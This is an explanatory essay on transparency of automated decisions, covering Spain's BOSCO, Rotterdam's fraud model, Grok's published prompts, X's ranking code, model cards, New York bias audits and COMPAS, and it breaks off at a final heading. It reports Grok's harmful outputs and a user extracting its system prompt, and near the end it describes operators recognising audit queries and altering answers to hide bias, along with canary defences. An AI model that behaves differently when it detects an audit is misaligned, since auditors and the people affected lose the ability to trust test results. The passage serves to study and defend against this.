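A household that has lost a benefit usually cares less about training data than about what turned its own file into a refusal. An operator who offers to publish that "logic" may mean any of four things:

| What the operator publishes | What outsiders can do with it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the rules | Compare the rules with the law | Whether the program follows the description |
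| Source code | Follow a case through the program step by step | What a model learned, if the program uses one |
| Written instructions for a language model | See what the operator asked the model to do | Whether the model does it |
| A trained model's parameters | Score as many real or invented cases as they like | Whether the scores are right |

"Source code" is the most confusing of these terms. If a program applies fixed rules, the code contains the rules. A learned model usually comes with two programs, one that trains it and one that runs it, but what it learned is in its parameters, which are often in a separate file. An authority could publish both programs but not the parameters, and outsiders still couldn't calculate a single score. Cnaf's score is easier to disclose because its few parameters fit in a table.

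### Spain's electricity subsidy

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Since late 2017, government software called BOSCO has determined who qualifies. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), a Supreme Court judgment on access to BOSCO's code, explains how it works. A customer applies to an electricity company, which enters the details of everyone in the household. BOSCO checks these against official records that the company can't see and displays a green or red flag. The company must follow the result. Customers with a red flag can complain to the consumer authorities, but BOSCO gives no reasons, so they may not know what to complain about.

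Some of them contacted Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates the public sector. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article from the Free Software Foundation Europe, describes a woman whose income was above the limit. The regulations still entitled her to the discount because she was a widow and a pensioner, but BOSCO automatically rejected her.

The number of recipients was also suspiciously low. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million people who might qualify, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. But Civio blamed the complicated application process as well as the software, so these totals don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly rejected.

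*El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a legal commentary from El Derecho, lists what Civio requested from the ministry in charge in 2018: BOSCO's technical specifications, the results of the tests that compared the program with its specification, the source code, and any other document that would explain how BOSCO worked. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which handles freedom of information complaints, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the Council considered protected as intellectual property. The Council rejected the ministry's arguments about national and public security.

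### Finding errors without the code

Civio received a functional analysis describing what the program should do and a set of use cases covering particular situations. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* includes both. In 2019 Civio reported that significant errors in BOSCO kept eligible people from getting the discount.

Documents like these can be enough to find an error in fixed rules, because the rules can be compared with the law. In a much simplified, invented version, the law grants a discount to anyone who has a low income *or* a minimum pension. Program A rejects everyone above the income limit without checking their pension. Program B checks both conditions, but the programmer has typed "and" instead of "or".

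| Applicant | Law | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, minimum pension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low income, no minimum pension | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Higher income, minimum pension | Yes | **No** | **No** |
| Higher income, no minimum pension | No | No | No |

A description of program A would include the order of the checks, so a reader who knows the law could spot the mistake without seeing any code. The description of program B would probably be correct, because its author wrote down what the program was supposed to do. Someone would have to read the code or run test cases to find program B's mistake. Outsiders can't easily test BOSCO, since electricity companies operate it and it looks up real people's records.

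Civio therefore still wanted the code, to find out whether BOSCO had further errors. At the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025, it also asked for just the part of the code that makes the decision, in case the court refused its main request. With that part, Civio could check whether the code included the criteria in the law.

### What the Supreme Court decided

By then Civio had lost twice, in December 2021 and in April 2024. The government had brought back the security arguments that the Transparency Council had rejected, and the lower courts accepted them. The courts relied on a report from the official whose department runs BOSCO. He warned that an attacker could study the code for a flaw nobody else knew about, then use it to read or change applicants' data, including whether someone has a disability or is a victim of gender violence, or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers.

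Spain's Supreme Court overturned these rulings on 11 September 2025. Civio had conceded at the hearing that copyright covers the program, but the court held that a protected interest does not automatically justify a refusal. The authority has to identify a specific harm, which the court then weighs against the public interest in access. The judges rejected Civio's argument that the government could not raise new objections in court.

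On intellectual property, the judges found only a "mere risk" of harm, according to Civio's English account of the ruling. The government had not explained how releasing the code would hurt it. The judges also gave the state's copyright less weight than they would have given a company's, because the state was not selling BOSCO.

The court accepted that releasing code can create security risks, but said that designers can usually foresee these risks and build the program to withstand them. It criticised the lower courts for taking the experts' warnings at face value, since an argument that applies to any source code would let the state refuse every request. It added that outside scrutiny may make a program safer, citing Spain's contact-tracing app, Radar Covid, but admitted that this benefit was as hypothetical as the harm. It also noted that the code contains the rules and not the applicants'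 data.

The court therefore found only that the government hadn't shown publishing BOSCO's code to be dangerous enough to justify secrecy, given what was at stake for applicants. Several features of BOSCO counted in favour of access: it decides automatically and without giving reasons, it affects people who need help, and any error has a "multiplier effect" because the program repeats it for everyone in the same position. The judges also noted that Spain had no independent authority checking that such programs work properly. If Spain created one, that reason for public access would be weaker.

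Civio writes that the ruling now applies to any program that public authorities use and that affects citizens. That goes somewhat further than the judgment, under which transparency "may" require access to the source code and courts must weigh each case. A ministry that refused to release a fraud score could argue that people would use it to avoid inspection, which is a more specific harm than anything the government showed for BOSCO. Other countries have decided differently. The FSFE article describes a Dutch case in which a volunteer requested the code of the parliament's debate-viewing app and lost.

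### After the ruling

The government still hadn't handed over the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's annual report, which lists enforcing the judgment as an aim for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a 25,000-euro grant to Civio for documenting which authorities ignore the ruling and what arguments they use. That description, from August 2026, doesn't mention the government delivering BOSCO's code, and Civio's public case file contains the functional analysis and the use cases but no code. So there is no public evidence yet of what the code would reveal beyond the errors Civio found in 2019.

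Seven years of litigation have therefore set an important precedent but, as far as is publicly known, revealed no further bugs. The documents that the ministry released in 2019 did more for people who were wrongly refused. The code is still of some value, since it could contain a mistake like program B's. But if an outsider can get only one thing quickly, a precise description of the rules is a good choice.

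Even the complete code would not explain some wrongful refusals. If an employee at the electricity company mistypes a household member's details, or the tax agency's records are out of date, a program with no errors will still show a red flag.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a trained model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports tested the model before they examined Amsterdam's Smart Check. They had sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Their *Methodology* describes the tests.

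Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a person, such as "Is your gender female?", and each path through the questions ends in a number. Each tree had up to nine questions. During training, each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To score someone, the model combined the numbers from all 500 trees and scaled the result to between 0 and 1.

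The city ranked everyone by score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation. That would be about 3,000 people, but the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 a year, partly because it did not always investigate the same person two years in a row.

A reader could print and read all 500 trees, with up to 4,500 questions, and still not see how being a woman affects someone's score, because the effect depends on that person's other answers. The practical way to find out is to run the model.

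It took the journalists nearly two years to get what they needed for that:

| Material | How they got it | What it let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, and the handbook for the city's data scientists | In the city's first response | See how the city built and tested the model |
| List of inputs, ranked by importance | In the first response | See that age mattered most |
| The city's own evaluations | In the first response | See how well the model worked overall |
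| Documents describing the inputs | Over the following year | Understand what each input recorded |
| Trained model file | In autumn 2022, when court action looked possible | Score any person, real or invented |
| Training data, without outcomes | By accident | Score thousands of realistic people |
| Outcomes of the investigations | Never | |

Code can show that a test exists, but not whether anyone ran it. The code in the first batch included a script to test whether the model picked out too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used it. Rotterdam also said that it had suspended the model after internal assessments found bias, so it must have checked for bias in some other way.

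Age came first in the importance ranking, with nearly three times the effect of the next input. This kind of ranking doesn't show the direction of an effect, so readers can't tell from it whether the model was more likely to flag younger or older people.

In the city's evaluations, the model was only 50 percent better than picking people at random. Random checks in Rotterdam had found some violation in about 21 percent of cases. If the 50 percent refers to this hit rate, investigations based on the model would have found a violation in about 32 percent of cases and nothing in the other two-thirds. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a bit harsher than the city's figure.

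### How the training data came out

Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. Instead it sent a web page with histograms showing how many people had each value of each input. When the journalists opened the page's source code, they found that the data behind the charts included the real records, one row per person, without names, phone numbers or postcodes.

The city said that "this should not have happened", reported the incident to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists moved the records to a secure location, consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, and decided to keep them until publication, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law.

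The journalists found a problem in the records that they couldn't have found in the code or the model file. The model gave more weight to age than to any other factor, but its training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880, because people under 27 made up almost 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients.

### Scoring the same people as men and as women

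The journalists wanted to know whether the model treated groups differently, and they used two tests. In the first, they scored the real records and compared groups. The model passes if a woman and a man have the same probability of landing among the highest scores:

*P*(flagged | woman) = *P*(flagged | man)

Women might fail this test because of their gender or because of something that goes with it, such as being younger on average. The second test separates the two by comparing people who are alike in every other characteristic, *c*:

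*P*(flagged | woman, *c*) = *P*(flagged | man, *c*)

A man and a woman who match on the other 314 inputs are almost impossible to find in real data, but anyone with the model file can create such a pair. The journalists made two copies of the training data, set everyone in the first copy to "man" and everyone in the second to "woman", and scored both copies. Each person then had two scores, based on inputs that differed only in gender. The journalists set the threshold for a flag at the score that marked off the top 10 percent of the original records.

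The model flagged about 11.3 percent of the people in the data as over the threshold when it treated them as women, and 9 percent when it treated the same people as men, a ratio of about 1.25. The baseline was 10 percent.

The two tests sometimes gave different results. In the real records, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender made a difference of almost 0.02. Women in the data must have had other characteristics that lowered their scores and hid part of the penalty. Parents were about 1.7 times over-represented among the highest scores in the real records, but making everyone a parent of one child raised the number of flags by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other characteristics common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

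Language mattered much more, and about 20 of the model's inputs related to it. People were 2.22 times as likely to score over the threshold when all the inputs on Dutch proficiency were set to "poor" as when they were set to "good". Changing age alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

The journalists also changed several characteristics at once. They compared a copy of the data in which everyone was a migrant mother with one in which everyone was a single Dutch man. The model flagged the migrant mothers more than five times as often. The journalists had built the profiles partly from characteristics they already knew raised the score, so the result shows how far the effects can add up, not what score a typical migrant mother would get.

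Editing records like this can produce impossible combinations. For example, someone with two children must be a parent, so the journalists had to change such inputs together. They found more than 130 of these dependencies by studying the code and the data. Some unlikely combinations remained, such as people over 60 with a young child, and a model's scores for people unlike those in its training data may not be meaningful. The journalists also repeated the tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones, and the results were mostly similar.

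### What they could not test without outcomes

The tests established that the model treated women as riskier than otherwise identical men, but not whether it was wrong to do so. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all score 0.6. If investigators would find a violation among 60 of the men and 60 of the women, the score means the same for both. If they would find one among 60 of the men but only 45 of the women, the model overestimates the women's risk. To tell these cases apart, the journalists needed the outcome of each investigation, which the city withheld on privacy grounds. Without the outcomes, they also couldn't calculate how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group. Amsterdam later gave them these error rates for Smart Check.

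The outcomes might not have settled the matter either. Rotterdam had chosen people for investigation in several ways, including at random, after anonymous tips, and through themed investigations of groups such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. A group that the city investigates more will have more recorded violations, even if it breaks the rules no more often than others. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21 percent in random checks. A fair comparison would use only the random checks, but the journalists did not know which records those were. The violation label covered both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud.

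Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar ones. It deserves credit for releasing the model, though it had stopped using that model in 2021 and declined to share details of the replacement it was working on. The findings may not apply fully to earlier years, because the city retrained the model annually and only about 70 percent of the inputs had stayed the same since 2017–2018.

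### Why code is enough for one and not the other

Someone with BOSCO's code could read it next to the regulations and mark each place where the two differ. Rotterdam's training code can't be checked this way, because no law specifies how much failing a language test should add to a fraud score. The code only makes a computer search for the combination of 315 inputs that best predicts the recorded violations. The resulting model depends on those records, and its quality has to be judged by what investigators later find.

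For a system of fixed rules, the source code covers the whole logic if it is the version in use. For a learned model, an outsider needs the parameters and input definitions to calculate scores, realistic records to see who gets high scores, and outcomes from random checks to see whether those scores are deserved. Rotterdam's training code was available first, but on its own it was less informative than the other materials about how the model treated people.

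### Grok's published instructions

Operators of language models can disclose the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's question. These are much easier to read than the model itself.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Within about two days, the company began publishing the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can see what has changed and when. In the first published version for replies on X, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

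In early July xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the line the same day, and many readers concluded that it was the cause. But on 12 July xAI said that an update to other code had, for about 16 hours, added some old instructions to the current ones. These included instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. If that is right, readers of the published instructions saw only part of what Grok received. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment. Outsiders could not repeat those experiments on the actual system because they did not have the code that combined the instructions.

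In a second incident that month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this with a question about Israel and Palestine, and got Grok to print its instructions, which did not mention consulting Musk. He suspected that Grok had inferred from xAI's ownership that Musk's views were relevant. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and changed the instructions to discourage the behaviour.

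Published instructions are good evidence of what an operator officially wants and when that changed. If a company claims that it never tells its chatbot to take a political position, one line in the file could refute it. The instructions are weaker evidence of what the chatbot will do, because the same instructions produce different behaviour in a differently trained model. If a benefits office published an instruction to "treat all applicants equally", readers still wouldn't know whether its system did so.

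Outsiders who can buy access to the same model can give it the published instructions and compare its output with the public chatbot's, using the kind of test used to check a model's identity. A difference could also mean that something is missing from the published file.

### X's ranking code

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code that selects posts for users' feeds. Its main component, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, estimated how likely a user was to like, reply to or report a post, among other actions. The code then multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. Twitter also published the weights, which included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report.

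An outsider can use these weights to compare hypothetical posts. Suppose the network predicts a 20 percent chance that a user will like post A and a 1 percent chance that the user will reply to it. Counting only these actions, post A scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. Post B has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.565 and ranks higher. But if there is also a 0.1 percent chance that the user will report post B, its score drops by 0.369 to 0.196, and post A ranks higher.

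Outsiders can learn some of the company's priorities from this, such as that it valued one reply as much as 27 likes. But they can't calculate the score of an actual post, because Twitter did not release the network's parameters or training data. The network might have learned that angry posts get more replies, in which case the weight on replies would push angry posts up the feed, but nobody could check this from the code. Twitter also kept retraining the network on new activity, so even a published copy would soon have been out of date.

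Readers of the code quickly found labels that marked whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it deleted them. That explanation was plausible, since the labels were in code that recorded metrics. But Twitter had left out some of its code, so readers couldn't search the whole system for other uses.

On 20 January 2026 X published code for a newer version, which relies mainly on a model based on Grok's design. X says in its notes that it has removed every hand-designed feature and most of the hand-written rules. The code still combines predicted likes, replies, reports and other actions into one score, but this time X left out the file with the weights, citing security. An outsider could therefore calculate the relative value of a reply from the 2023 release but not from this one, although both were releases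 of "the algorithm". The newer system also depends more on what its model has learned, so the code contains less of the decision logic than it did in 2023.

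## Publishing test results: model cards and bias audits

Journalists could use Rotterdam's model file to score anyone, but they couldn't tell from it whether the scores were right. A rival view is that outsiders mainly need to know how often a system is wrong and for whom, and don't need to know how it works, just as car buyers compare crash-test ratings without seeing the engineering drawings.

Crash-test ratings depend on who sits in the car. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) points out that crash tests began to include dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. The paper recommends that developers of AI models look for such differences before release and publish what they find.

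### The parts of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model should come with a *model card* of one or two pages, in nine parts:

| Part | What the developer writes there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance |
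| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | The test data and why the developer chose them |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise the basic distribution over groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them |
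| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and further tests to run |

One of their two sample cards is for a model that detects smiles in photos. When the model labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An overall figure can hide an error like this, as in these invented results from 1,000 photos:

| | Photos | Wrong answers | Error rate |
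|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Younger men | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Older women | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Older men | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% |

The developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94 percent. Splitting the results by sex would show an error rate of 7.6 percent for men, which looks tolerable, and splitting them by age would show 22 percent for older people. Only splitting them by both sex and age would show that the model is wrong for two in five older men. The same model would therefore perform far worse than advertised in a care home with mostly male residents.

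Error rates measured on small groups are also uncertain. With only 50 photos of older men, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 27 and 54 percent. Because of this uncertainty, the researchers ask developers to publish confidence intervals.

The other sample card, for a model that rates comments for toxicity, shows how much results can differ between versions. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated such words much more evenly.

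"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and that standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards were unlikely in the near term. It also recommended third-party audits.

### System cards, and how complete the documents are

A *system card* extends the idea to a whole product. For a chatbot, it would cover the filters, standing instructions and search tools as well as the model. But according to *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), these documents take a lot of work to write and update, and they contain mostly description rather than numbers.

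*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and rated how fully each card covered 11 topics. More than 90 percent of the cards included the model's architecture, its computing needs and some measure of performance. Only about 60 percent named uses to avoid, and about 20 percent covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's outputs. The interpretability gap is perhaps less serious than it looks, because that topic was optional in the original proposal for model cards. But every developer was supposed to name unsuitable uses, and a buyer needs that warning before choosing a model.

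Like the transparency index, this study measured whether developers covered a topic, not whether what they wrote was true. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got.

### Bias audits in New York City

Developers write model cards about their own models, usually by choice. By contrast, New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a bias audit of hiring tools, which it defines as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must test how the tool affects candidates of different races and sexes. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

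The duty falls on employers and employment agencies that use a covered tool in the city, not on the vendors that make most of these tools. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use a tool only if the tool's latest bias audit is no more than a year old. The employer must publish a summary in the jobs section of its website, with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group and the results, and keep it there until six months after last using the tool. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped make, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

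The main result is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0 percent). The impact ratio for women is 47.0 ÷ 48.0, or 0.98. The auditor also has to calculate impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

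People usually compare these ratios with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal employment guidelines, a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination and should be investigated further. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply, although the figure might be used against the employer under other laws.

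In the department's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, or 41.2 percent, against 52.2 percent of white men, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because figures for small groups are unstable, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. These 17 women are well under that limit, so the auditor could omit the one ratio that might alarm a reader.

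### What the impact ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group, even if it rejected many good candidates. A low ratio also doesn't prove that the tool misjudged anyone, because the ratio doesn't take qualifications into account.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women are in the top half. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The published audit would show only the 0.92.

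Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool, provided they have contributed their own data or have never used the tool. If a tool selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 30 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for management jobs, it selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group overall, so the pooled ratio of selection rates is 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

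The city's rules leave much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and the researchers running the study found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time.

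The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software but have different duties. A company that weights the tool's score at 50 percent and work experience at 30 percent needs an audit, while one that weights each at 40 percent does not. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its use and doesn't have to publish that decision, so the study doesn't show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law.

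The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. They list several possible explanations:

| Why there is no audit to be found | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
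| It is using a covered tool while it looks for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It published the audit somewhere obscure | Probably, since the rules require a conspicuous place |

All six look the same from outside. If 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean 45 percent of them complied. If 300 did, the rate would be 6 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows how many used them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

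The published audits may not be typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told the researchers' colleagues in interviews that many tools, if not most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

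Employers have a reason to hold back bad results. By the researchers' calculation, breaking the law costs at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The risk of a federal case may be falling. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Burrows used to chair the federal agency that enforces that protection.

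### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city's enforcement has relied mostly on complaints, even though applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The auditors phoned the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

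The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. So even a published audit is weak evidence that an employer has met the law's requirements. But all 32 companies were on lists of employers known to have published something, so the comparison doesn't cover companies that published no audit.

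Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised to check that employers renew their audits every year and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. It would not set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because compliance is so hard to observe. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it could and rarely did.

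Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a research division for data-heavy investigations, and it recommends that companies inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The dispute over COMPAS

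Good outcome figures do not always settle an argument. The classic example is COMPAS, a score that American courts and parole boards have used to estimate someone's risk of committing another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, calculated the score from 137 questionnaire variables and kept the formula secret.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of risk scores given to defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed the scoring tool, denied that the scores were biased and used a different measure of fairness. It argued that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended.

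As with the benefits office's wrongful flags, both sides could be right. Here the conflict comes from different rates of reoffending, as in these invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Labelled high risk and do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |

In each group, 60 percent of the people labelled high risk reoffend, and the label catches 60 percent of those who reoffend. But among people who don't reoffend, the score wrongly labels 20 of 50 in group A (40 percent) and 10 of 75 in group B (13 percent). This follows from the arithmetic:

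wrongly labelled share = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *s* is the share of reoffenders who are labelled high-risk. If *v* and *s* are the same for two groups and the score makes some mistakes, the group with the higher *p* must have a larger share of its members wrongly labelled. No amount of outcome data would remove this conflict.

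As a second argument, ProPublica used a regression to predict the scores from age, criminal record, race and other factors, and found that race mattered even when the other factors were equal. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, thought this result came from a wrong assumption about the formula. ProPublica's regression had assumed that the score falls by the same amount with each year of age, as Northpointe's documentation described.

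The researchers tested this with the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no earlier record. If the documentation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead they fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from then to 50, and by 0.021 after that. A regression that assumes a straight line would fit these scores badly, particularly for the young. Because Black defendants in the data were younger on average, it could attribute an effect of age to race.

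Next they subtracted the age curve and tried to predict what was left of the score. Adding race barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error in their most accurate model from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal record.

They couldn't confirm this, however, because they had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on drug use. One of the missing items is about how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers may well differ by race. Northpointe could have settled the matter by publishing its formula. Without it, outsiders had two incompatible accounts of the role of race, both based on the same public records.

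Rudin and colleagues also dismiss the gap in wrongful labels, arguing that it ignores age. They show that a score based on age alone would look just as unfair by that measure. This argument is less convincing. Someone whom a court wrongly treats as dangerous is harmed whether the reason is race or youth, and ProPublica could measure that harm without the formula, though it needed the formula to explain it.

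Averages also do little to help a person whose score is wrong. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, lost his bid for parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found an error on his form, but he couldn't show that it had affected his score because he didn't know how COMPAS weighted the answers. Published error rates by group would not have given him that information.

### Passing a test and behaving differently in use

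Even an honest published result may be out of date, since a New York audit can be almost a year old. An operator can also cheat by recognising the auditor's invented applicants and changing some of the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how few changes this takes. In an audit with 200 queries from each of two groups, one changed answer shifts a group's selection rate by half a percentage point, so two changes hide a gap of one point and 20 hide a gap of ten. If one group has only 40 queries, four changes in that group hide a ten-point gap.

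One defence is to include some queries to which the auditor already knows the system's real answer, known as *canaries*. The auditor might have got these answers earlier through the operator's ordinary public service. If the operator alters one of them, the auditor notices the mismatch. With *n* queries, *k* randomly placed canaries and *m* altered answers, the chance of catching the operator is one minus the chance that it misses every canary:

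chance of detection = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* queries out of *n*. For the balanced audit of 400 queries, this gives:

| Gap to hide | Altered answers | Caught with 20 canaries | Caught with 60 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 10% | 28% |
| 10 points | 20 | 65% | 96% |

Canary queries are good at exposing large frauds but often miss small ones, which is tolerable if small gaps matter less. They fail completely if the operator can recognize them, and they also need a reliable source of real answers. Members of the public can't send test applicants to most employers' hiring tools.

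*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests that auditors use what they already know about the task. An auditor with similar data of its own can estimate which answers a plausible model would give and treat answers far outside that range as suspicious. But the operator can respond by changing as few answers as possible, so that the altered set still looks like an honest model's output. The study's detection method works only when even this smallest change takes the answers outside the plausible range.

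Other researchers try to stop the operator from recognising the test. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes methods that hide the auditor's queries in a larger set, so that the operator doesn't know which answers to alter. It also raises the problem of an auditor who colludes with the operator, which most of this research assumes won't happen. Such an auditor can do every calculation correctly but use answers that the model never gave.

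Cheating could be even simpler in New York, where audits normally use records of past selections that the employer or vendor supplies, so there may be no queries to manipulate. Suppose a tool selected 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If the employer left 25 rejected women out of the file, the rate for women would rise to 40 of 75 and the ratio to 0.89. Canaries wouldn't catch this, so the auditor would have to compare the file with the employer's own record of who applied.

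## The objection that disclosure helps people cheat

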